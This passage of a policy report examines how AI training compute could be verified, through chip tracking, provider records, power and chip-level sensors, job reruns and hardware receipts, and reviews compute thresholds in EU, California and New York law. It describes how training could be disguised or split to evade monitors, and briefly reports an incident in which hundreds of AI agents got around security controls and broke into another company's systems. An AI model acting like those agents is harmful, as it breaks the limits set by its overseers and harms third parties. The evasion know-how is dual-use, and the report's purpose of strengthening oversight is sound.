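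A company's purchase invoices leave out chips it rents and chips another firm bought on its behalf, and they don't show how any chip was used. Payments to cloud providers can reveal some of the rented chips. Baker and colleagues list financial audits as supplementary evidence, along with information from data center suppliers, inspections and satellite images. The images can show a large new building, but not whose jobs run inside it.

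*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. The chip supply chain is narrow, so counting can start at a few points. Data centers are harder to find, and a developer may be able to split one training run across several smaller ones. The count has to continue after the sale because chips can be moved.

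### Cloud providers' records

When an AI company rents a cluster, the provider has records that the company cannot edit. The provider knows which hardware the company reserved and for how long, and it monitors network traffic and energy use to keep the equipment running. According to Heim and colleagues, this is probably enough to recognise frontier training and estimate its compute, but a provider without the company's code and data could not verify what data went into the training or whether a particular safety test had run. A provider could therefore contradict an entry that described a big training run as serving customers, but it could not tell whether a research job was for safety or capabilities.

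*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers calculate each customer's FLOP from the number of chips, their active time, peak speed and utilisation. Providers would check the result against billed hours and report twice a year to the US export control agency or accredited auditors.

The billing check is weaker when a customer leases a whole cluster. The provider of Cluster B might charge for 20,000 chips × 720 hours, or 14.4 million chip-hours a month, whether or not the chips were used. Such a bill confirms the cluster's capacity, but the auditor also needs the provider's utilisation or energy data to find out whether the chips were in use.

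Provider records lose much of their value when the provider and the AI developer are the same company, as with Google and DeepMind. Managers with a reason to alter the developer's log may also have authority over the data center's records. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to internal providers, so that a company could not escape them by calling its compute use internal. This would help because two teams would have to keep consistent records, but it would not make the second record independent. A close partner's records are partly independent. Amazon, for example, has its own staff and systems, but it could lose a very large customer if it reported Anthropic.

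#### Training runs split into pieces

Providers' records could also expose a training run that a developer had divided to keep each piece below a reporting threshold. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes pooling records across providers and adding up all of a customer's work that might be training. If the total or its rate of growth passes a limit, inspectors investigate further. The method accepts false alarms to avoid missing a run.

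Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would catch every form of splitting they considered, with one exception that depends on future advances in training methods. Disguising the work does not help much, because it can add activity but cannot reduce the compute the training needs. However, they reasoned through these cases and did not test the method on real frontier workloads. The method also requires providers to verify their customers' identities and share records, which providers do only in part. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rent from at least six between them.

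### Power at the site

Every operation uses energy, so a verifier can check the record against a meter on the site's power supply without relying on the company's software. But total energy is a poor measure of total compute, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham showed in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). On Nvidia A100 chips, an operation in the declared number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 trillionths of a joule, depending mostly on the data. A verifier who knows only the total energy has to allow for the higher figure. If the declared work used the lower one, the difference could power hidden operations, the least energy-intensive of which used about 0.51 trillionths of a joule.

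Suppose the declared work takes up 42% of a chip's capacity, which is the worst case for the verifier. The hidden work could then amount to:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.90 of the chip's capacity

Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The total can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and the chip processes shorter numbers faster. The total is a theoretical limit, but in a demonstration the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity while keeping total energy use within the range honest work could explain.

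The verifier can narrow the range by re-running the declared work and measuring its energy use. If the verifier also knew the clock speed of the company's chips, this would lower the limit from 1.16 to 0.34, but no method of observing clock speed is ready to deploy. Without the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1. It falls to 0.059 under all the additional restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues considered, including assumptions about what kind of work a cheater would hide. If that figure held for newer chips, the invented company's two clusters could still hide about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, more than the EU threshold.

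The pattern of power use is more informative than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested a detector for this rhythm on simulated data. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter only needs to take two readings a second.

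The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small experiments, the disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

These results need testing at a real data center. Some ordinary work, such as large batches of requests processed offline, has a similar pattern, and equipment that smooths a site's power draw can flatten the signal. A frontier company is also allowed to train models at most of its sites, where the alarm would sound constantly without indicating a violation. The detector would be most useful at a site that the company had declared was only serving customers.

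### Sensors beside the chips

A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable gives a much more detailed signal than a site meter. It also doesn't rely on the company's software, which reads ordinary telemetry and could falsify it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Given five seconds of these recordings, their classifier could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before.

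They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise on a classifier that had learned only from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model. Adding a rule aimed at one feature of training raised that to at least 98%, but a verifier would not always know which rule to add.

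#### Learning only what permitted work looks like

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method in which the verifier records the permitted work and treats anything that looks different as suspicious, so it needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 GPU while it idled, served a small language model, trained that model or did non-AI work. Some of the training was disguised in one of five ways. A detection model, fitted only to data from idling and serving, scored each five-second window by how much it differed from permitted work. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing prohibited training, disguised or not.

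In the next test, the detector ran continuously over a day of recordings and raised an alarm whenever three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. The day included 188 complete episodes of training hidden within serving, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The detector caught all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That false-alarm rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the false alarm occurred. It was serving for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a true rate as high as six false alarms an hour during serving. Even one false alarm every 8.8 hours would add up to about 8,000 an hour across the invented company's 70,000 chips. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips raising them at once, but Kimpson tested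 only one chip and so could not test this approach.

The language model also had only 168 million parameters, about one six-hundredth as many as the invented company's model. The disguises were not designed to defeat this detector, and they did not include the one that worked best against Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier.

The method also depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the verifier leaves something out by mistake, the problem is usually obvious. When Kimpson removed idle time from the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But if the company trains a model while the verifier is recording, the detector can learn to accept training and give no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level. The detector then missed the hardest disguised run completely but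 still flagged over 99% of ordinary training, so a verifier who tested it with ordinary training would have thought it was working.

Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and test the detector with training that closely resembles permitted work. The recording should also cover several days, because with recordings from a single session, the detector falsely flagged 29% of the serving windows from other days.

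An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be harmless. This makes the method a poor fit for a research cluster, where staff run new code every day and nobody could record all the permitted work in advance. It works better for a cluster that serves a few known models.

#### Fingerprinting network traffic

Sensors on network cables could supplement the power readings. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving a data center. The company would later have to show that its declared jobs accounted for that traffic. The device would not stop a hidden job, and the design is still schematic.

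### Running jobs again

Meters and sensors can show that chips were busy, but an auditor also needs to know whether the recorded job explains the activity. The auditor can check this with the checkpoint rerun described in the previous section. The result is more convincing if the rerun uses machines the company does not control, though small hardware differences can prevent an exact match.

Repeating the work also shows how much compute it should have needed. If a job logged at 100,000 hours would take only 80,000 on the same chips, the company has to explain the other 20,000. Without this check, it could hide a job by adding that job's hours to the ones it declared.

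The auditor can save compute by repeating only a random sample of the work. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives the example of a job with 1,000 blocks of computation, 10% of which are false. Checking ten random blocks gives a 65% chance of finding at least one false block. If the invented company's pretraining run were divided into 1,000 blocks, repeating ten would take about 42,000 H100-hours. Dividing the run into 10,000 blocks would reduce this to 4,200 hours, with the same chance of detection if 10% of the blocks were still false.

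As with the frozen log, the company should commit to its evidence before the auditor chooses what to check. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the company then enters the chosen evidence into a secure computing environment, which releases only the result that both sides agreed to disclose. This would protect trade secrets better than handing over the code, but someone has to build an environment that both sides trust.

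Cryptographic proofs could eventually replace some of this work. A company would publish a mathematical proof that it had run a computation correctly, and anyone could check the proof without trusting the company's chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies cost as the main obstacle. Repeating part of a training run is much cheaper but gives only statistical confidence. Neither method can find a job the company never declared.

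### Signed receipts and compute accounting

A chip could keep its own record of the jobs it runs. When a job finished, the chip would sign a receipt identifying the code and data the job used and the model it produced. The signature would use a secret key stored inside the chip, so nobody could forge a receipt without extracting the key.

If the receipts also covered running time, they would allow what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the company verifies as many chip-hours as it can and then shows that too few remain for a violation. Suppose Cluster B has 36 million H100-equivalent hours available in a month, and its receipts account for 30 million hours of work and 2 million of idle time. The remaining 4 million hours would provide about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but they would reach the threshold at 70%. The verifier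 should therefore assume the highest utilisation that a skilled team could plausibly achieve, and carry the unverified hours forward from month to month.

This argument fails if the company can withhold receipts and pass off the missing hours as idle time. To prevent this, the chip's basic software would have to produce a receipt for every job, and the company would have to be unable to replace that software without being detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines how such a system might work, but warns that the security features of current AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined attacker. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technologies. Some flaws are built into the hardware, and fixing them could mean replacing millions of chips.

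Receipts also may not be independent of the company being checked. A chip's vendor usually approves the chip's basic software, so if Google used receipts from its own TPUs, it would be vouching for itself.

Nvidia's recent Hopper and Blackwell chips already offer a limited version of the technology, called confidential computing, which protects data during a computation and can confirm which program ran. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable today, at limited scale, for computations that are not very sensitive, but a frontier company's training runs are among the most sensitive.

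### Domestic audits and treaties

A domestic auditor and a treaty inspector need different combinations of evidence, mainly because a government can legally compel companies in its jurisdiction to answer questions but cannot compel a rival state.

| Evidence | State in December 2026 | Domestic audit | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier invoices | Usable now | Essential | Useful if inspectors can also track the chips |
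| Cloud providers' records | The data exist, but providers share little | Essential for rented clusters | Weak if the provider answers to the rival state |
| Site power | Meters exist; training detection tested in simulation | Cheap cross-check | Useful if inspectors control the meter |
| Sensors beside chips | Tested on single chips | Seldom worth the disruption | Promising for clusters that only serve models |
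| Re-running jobs | Possible on the company's premises | Sample the largest jobs | Needs a data center that both sides trust |
| Hardware receipts | Limited versions on some chips | Supporting evidence | Not secure enough |

For a domestic audit, the best combination is invoices, provider records and a sample of repeated jobs. None of these needs new hardware, and the law can punish a supplier or provider that lies. To hide a cluster, the company would need help from outsiders who had little to gain and could go to prison. These checks are weakest for a cluster like A, which the company owns and operates itself. For such a cluster, the auditor should spend more time on site power, physical inspections and interviews with the engineers who maintain the machines.

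A treaty inspector has to assume that the other government might order its companies, cloud providers and utilities to give the same false answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms available now are of limited use for treaties, while those best suited to them still need research or remain speculative. An early treaty would therefore have to rely on physical access. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras to check that the chips stayed in place, and bring their own meters. Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the network connections between groups of chips, so that each group can still serve a model but cannot efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could then check the cables instead of working out what every chip was doing.

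People may also report what the instruments miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence the most ready to use of their main methods, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state determined to cheat. Hiding a cluster of thousands of chips for months would require engineers, electricians and managers to keep the secret. A treaty could protect anyone who reported the cluster and give inspectors the right to visit the reported site.

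## Reporting against compute thresholds in law

The EU, California and New York have passed laws that give a company extra duties once a model's training compute exceeds a set threshold, while treaty inspections remain a proposal. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
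| Line | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Company size | Any | Most duties need revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| First filing | Notice within two weeks | Published safety framework; a report by each model's release | Disclosure statement before developing or operating a model |
| Who receives filings | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
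| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the largest EU fine would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. EU officials can also obtain the compute figure, whereas the two states use compute only to decide which companies and models their laws cover.

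### Notice and documentation in the EU

A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or the developer learning that it will, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. The notice must show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means giving a compute figure and explaining it. The developer can also argue in the notice that the model is an exception. The two-week limit remains in the European Commission's *Article 52*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026.

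The developer then has to evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with an older base model therefore has about eight months left to reconstruct any compute records it did not keep.

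A model below the compute threshold can still be given systemic-risk status. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two routes to that status, and the Commission can designate a model even if nobody has notified the Commission about it.

A separate duty to document compute starts far below 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes training compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Most open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

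The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025, includes a form for meeting this duty. A company enters its training compute in FLOP, how it measured or estimated that figure, and the training time in both calendar days and chip-days. An official could multiply the chip-days by a plausible chip speed to check whether the FLOP figure is roughly right. Companies that sign the code also agree to keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release and to protect them from unintended changes. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the duty to document comes from the Act, so it applies to them too.

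The company does not have to publish the form, so the compute figures that Our World in Data wants may already exist in documents that EU officials can request but the public cannot.

Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine a company that refuses a request for documents or gives a misleading answer. It can ask for any additional information it needs to check compliance, which could include scheduler logs, though the law does not mention them.

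### California's reports

SB 53 took effect in January 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). Under the text California enacted, a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10²⁶ operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most duties apply only to companies that meet both tests (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

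Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but no compute figure. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish a framework that explains how they manage such risks, including any capability thresholds they set, and review it every year. Smaller developers that publish nothing break the law too, but its penalties apply only to large developers.

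The most relevant duty for a compute registry concerns internal use. Every three months, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

The law doesn't specify what these assessments must measure. A company could write one from test results and interviews without consulting its usage logs, and the summary need not mention how many tokens its agents processed or how many chips they used. An official could then read that the risk was low without learning how many people or agents had used the model, or for how long.

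SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect compute records. The Attorney General can sue for penalties and could seek records during a case, but would first need a reason to bring one. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. A company that had checked its claims against a registry could more easily use that exception. However, a false compute figure might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk.

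### New York's additions

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) copies California's compute and revenue tests and most of its duties. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's guide *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company that wants to send its internal-use summaries on a different schedule needs the agreement of New York's new office, whereas in California it only has to inform the state.

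A large developer must have a current version of the new disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. According to the text from the New York State Senate, the statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. It does not list models or compute, so it contains much less than a national model registry would. The company renews it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pays a share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file or for leaving false information uncorrected.

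The office can also require additional reporting by regulation, which may be the most important difference from California. It could probably require reports of training compute without a new law.

An earlier version of the act would have let the state's Attorney General see a company's full safety protocol while the public saw a redacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, companies send their reports to the new office instead. They can redact what they publish, but they must describe the redactions and keep the removed material for five years.

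### The federal rule that covered clusters

The US government once had a reporting rule that came closer to a compute registry. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told companies to report any plans to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations. Companies also had to report how they protected these models, who held them and how they had performed in safety tests.

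The order also required anyone who acquired, built or owned a large enough computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations a second in one data center, with fast links between the machines. A cluster with that peak could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month, so the two thresholds were consistent.

How close the invented company's Cluster A came to the threshold would have depended on the number format. Its 50,000 H100s have a combined peak of 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, half the threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic the peak is 9.9 × 10¹⁹, and about 530 more chips would have put the cluster over the threshold.

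Officials could have compared the cluster reports with the model reports. If a company owned a cluster above the reporting threshold but reported no large training run for a year, officials could have asked how it was using the chips. The EU, California and New York laws do not require companies to list their clusters.

The Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before the department had finished the rule. Federal action since then has mostly aimed to limit state regulation. Trump signed an order targeting state AI regulation a few days before New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review noted. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but an act of Congress could override one. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, would block state laws on AI model development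 for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December 2026, so companies still have to prepare for the state laws.

### Stating a number and keeping the logs

A duty to report a figure is different from a duty to keep the records that would let someone check it.

| Rule | Must the company state its compute? | Must it keep the job records? |
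|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the notice and the documentation | Not expressly; signatories of the code keep the documentation for ten years |
| California SB 53 | No | No; it keeps only material redacted from published documents, for five years |
| New York RAISE Act | No, unless the new office requires it | Same as California |
| Former US order | Training plans and each large cluster's capacity | Not specified |

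No law in the table expressly requires a company to keep its scheduler logs. A company could file an EU form with a figure of 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, keep the form for ten years and delete the logs after six months. If the Commission later asked how the company reached the figure, the company might have only a spreadsheet to show.

The state laws have a gap at an earlier stage, because a company decides for itself whether a model has passed 10²⁶ operations. If it calculates 9 × 10²⁵, it has no frontier model to report, and no official sees the calculation. If that figure is wrongly below the threshold, there is no filing in which somebody might have noticed the mistake. The company should therefore keep a signed calculation for every model that comes near a threshold, including those it decides are below.

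### An alert before the job starts

The countdown to the EU deadline can begin before training does. According to a passage in the AI Act's preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, companies allocate compute to a training run in advance, so they can know before the run ends that a model will cross the threshold. Checking the totals once a month is too slow, because a new model trained on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

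A registry can check a job against legal compute thresholds when someone submits it. The submission identifies the parent model, so the software can look up the compute already used for that model, add the planned amount, and compare the total with each legal threshold, using that law's counting rule.

Before its later fine-tune, the invented company's released model was 5 × 10²³ FLOP below the EU line. The fine-tune used 10²⁴. On 2,048 H100s at 40% utilisation, it would take about 14 days and cross the line halfway through. Suppose the dates were these:

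| Date | Event | Latest date for the EU notice, counting from this event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A researcher submits the plan; the registry projects 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP and alerts the legal team | |
| 8 March | The company approves the job | 22 March |
| 15 March | The job starts | |
| 22 March | The total passes 10²⁵ | 5 April |
| 29 March | The job ends | |
| 30 April | Somebody adds up the month's compute and notices | Already at least 25 days late |

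The safest reading is that the notice is due by 22 March, because the company knew when it approved the job that the model would cross the threshold. The alert on 1 March gives the legal team three weeks to check the total and decide whether to argue that the model is an exception. If the company cancels the job after giving notice, it can simply tell the Commission.

The software has to track each model's lineage, not just add up a project's jobs. Suppose two teams each plan a fine-tune of 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If both start from the released model, they produce two models at 9.8 × 10²⁴, and neither crosses the threshold. If the second team starts from the first team's result, its model reaches 1.01 × 10²⁵ and does cross. Each job is far below the threshold by itself, and the project total is the same in both cases.

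A company with gaps in its records should also set an earlier alert. If its actual compute use could be 30% higher than estimated, a projected total of 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP may really be 10²⁵, and someone should look for unrecorded jobs before approving another one.

To comply with the state laws, the company needs the alert before a large pretraining run begins, because it becomes a frontier developer under California law when the run starts, and New York requires the disclosure statement before development.

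### Frontier models below the line

Reporting against compute thresholds may track the wrong quantity. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fell below 10²⁶ operations, including, according to Kaplan, some that advanced the frontier. "In many cases they used considerably less", according to the passage that backslashN quotes. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figures include reinforcement learning.

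If that is right, the definition of a "frontier model" in two state laws leaves out most of the recent models from one of the world's leading developers. California encourages companies to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold, but does not require it. The quarterly summaries of internal risk also cover only frontier models, so a company could use a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations to run thousands of agents doing its research and leave them out of the summaries.

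Better training methods will make the problem worse. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and a fixed threshold can't keep up with that change. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that efficiency gains could produce riskier models below the threshold, but it expected the other major labs to cross it soon. A year later, most of the models Anthropic released were still below the threshold.

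Compute limits in international agreements face the same difficulty. backslashN worries about plans to publish new training methods on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster large enough to use them. About 7,900 H100s, only 0.04% of the world's AI computing power, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. If a frontier model needs fewer operations than that, inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters.

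This objection is very strong against using 10²⁶ FLOP as the only test of danger, but weaker against the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵. It is also unclear from Kaplan's statement how many of the models were below 10²⁵, or whether the totals include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU counts.

### Lower lines and wider triggers

IT之家 reports that Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has proposed lowering it to 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal more credible, though Anthropic does not know its competitors' figures.

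McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. A lawyer quoted by Newsweek described hundreds of AI agents working together to get around security controls and break into another company's systems. But a lower threshold might not have made the incident reportable in California unless legislators also widened SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. That definition mostly requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger.

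A lower compute threshold is still the easiest improvement, and the revenue test would exempt small companies from most duties. The threshold would need regular revision, and Casper and colleagues suggest a review every three to six months. California's Department of Technology will review SB 53's definitions only once a year, and its recommendations take effect only if the legislature acts on them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the law covered, but legislators replaced that power with the annual review, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The European Commission can change the EU threshold without passing a new act.

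Another answer is to regulate the company as well as the model. Casper and colleagues mention regulating developers or whole families of models, and they recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger a duty. Most duties in California's SB 53, by contrast, apply only to companies that pass both a compute test and a revenue test. The law would not apply at all to a company with $40 billion in revenue but no model above 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A law that required a company to pass only one of the two tests would cover it.

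A company-wide trigger suits internal use particularly well. The danger from thousands of agents doing AI research depends on what they can do and how many are running, and neither is easy to infer from the size of one training run. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a California bill, SB 27, introduced on 7 December 2026, that goes further than reporting. It would cap the share of compute that a company can use for AI research, set a minimum for safety and security, and delay the use of new models in research. Mowshowitz supports the bill but notes that the OpenAI researcher known as Roon is uneasy about caps on the share of compute. That unease is reasonable, because a cap would depend heavily on who labels the jobs. Relabelling two doubtful jobs was enough to raise the invented company's safety share from 6% to 15%.

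Company-wide triggers can miss a small company with very efficient methods. They can also miss models that are risky for reasons unrelated to their size. The Carnegie Endowment cites DeepSeek's models, which fell below California's compute threshold even though US government tests found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

Compute could serve as a first filter, followed by tests of the model to determine what happens next. One advantage of compute over test scores is that a company knows it before the model exists. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether companies can determine in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute meets both criteria well, at least if a registry exists.

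Kaplan discusses pretraining loss as a middle option between measuring compute and testing the model. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong the model will be after pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so a regulator that replaced compute with loss would still need other tests.

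The best arrangement would combine three measures. A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP gives officials early notice of most large models, a company-wide duty covers internal use of models of any size, and a power to designate individual models covers some of those the threshold misses. The EU already has the 10²⁵ threshold and the designation power, while California has neither.

### Verifying compliance in California

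California's approach goes back to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended the principle of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a long Carnegie Endowment study published in November 2026, examines how to put that principle into practice. It explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. This approach is mainly meant to produce evidence for later laws, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed.

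Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step but conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also count which companies the law should cover among the early decisions that will shape the state's approach for years. Several contributors, as the study discloses, now work for organisations with a stake in that decision, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives the reports.

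Their criticism applies especially to compute. California trusts each company to decide whether its models are above the compute threshold, and gives no agency a routine way to verify the decision. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) announced AB 1 on 7 December. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ and place outside evaluators inside frontier companies. With access to a registry, those evaluators could check the models a company had left out of its filings as well as the ones it had reported.

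## Using the record to support companies' risk reports

California and New York require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but each company decides which abilities count as dangerous and what to do about them. A typical framework sets a capability threshold, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The company tests its models for that ability, and a model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. The company then describes the results in a risk report.

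Many statements in risk reports are about which models the company tested, when it tested them and who was already using them. A compute registry can help check these statements, but it cannot show whether a model is dangerous.

### The current frameworks

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an unreleased model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company tightened security around Astra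 without waiting for proof that it had reached that level. It also decided to rewrite the framework and described this as part of a broader tightening of standards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it runs "early warning" tests meant to alert it before a model reaches one. For advanced AI research abilities, it reviews the safety case before large internal deployments as well as public releases.

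In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its Responsible Scaling Policy now relies heavily on periodic risk reports. The second report, published in August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It raised the rating for misalignment, the risk that models act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low".

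The thresholds can change between reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Someone comparing two reports should therefore check whether the model changed or the threshold did.

### When compute set the timing of tests

Early frameworks used increases in compute to decide when to test models. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", OpenAI's draft framework that year called for them after every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for them after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set time intervals for testing, because a model can improve through fine-tuning that uses little compute.

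Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in methods. Suppose a company's new model uses three times as much compute as its last one, and better methods make each operation worth 1.5 of the old ones. Effective compute has then grown 4.5-fold, enough to trigger tests under a rule that requires them after fourfold growth. If the improvement in methods were only 1.3-fold, effective compute would have grown 3.9-fold and the company could wait. A registry can supply the threefold figure, but researchers have to estimate the improvement in methods, and a small error in that estimate can change whether the tests are required.

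OpenAI and Google DeepMind later dropped their fixed multiples, but the EU's code of practice still lists training compute among the measures a company can use to schedule lighter tests between full evaluations. This use is sensible because a registry can trigger a test each time total compute passes an agreed amount during a long run, and an auditor can check whether the test followed.

### Which models the company tested, and when

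Anthropic's August report discusses unreleased models as well as public ones. To check that such a report covers every model it should, an auditor can list every model that staff used before the report's cutoff date. A training run produces many saved versions of a model, so the company needs a rule for which ones count, such as counting any model used outside the team that trained it.

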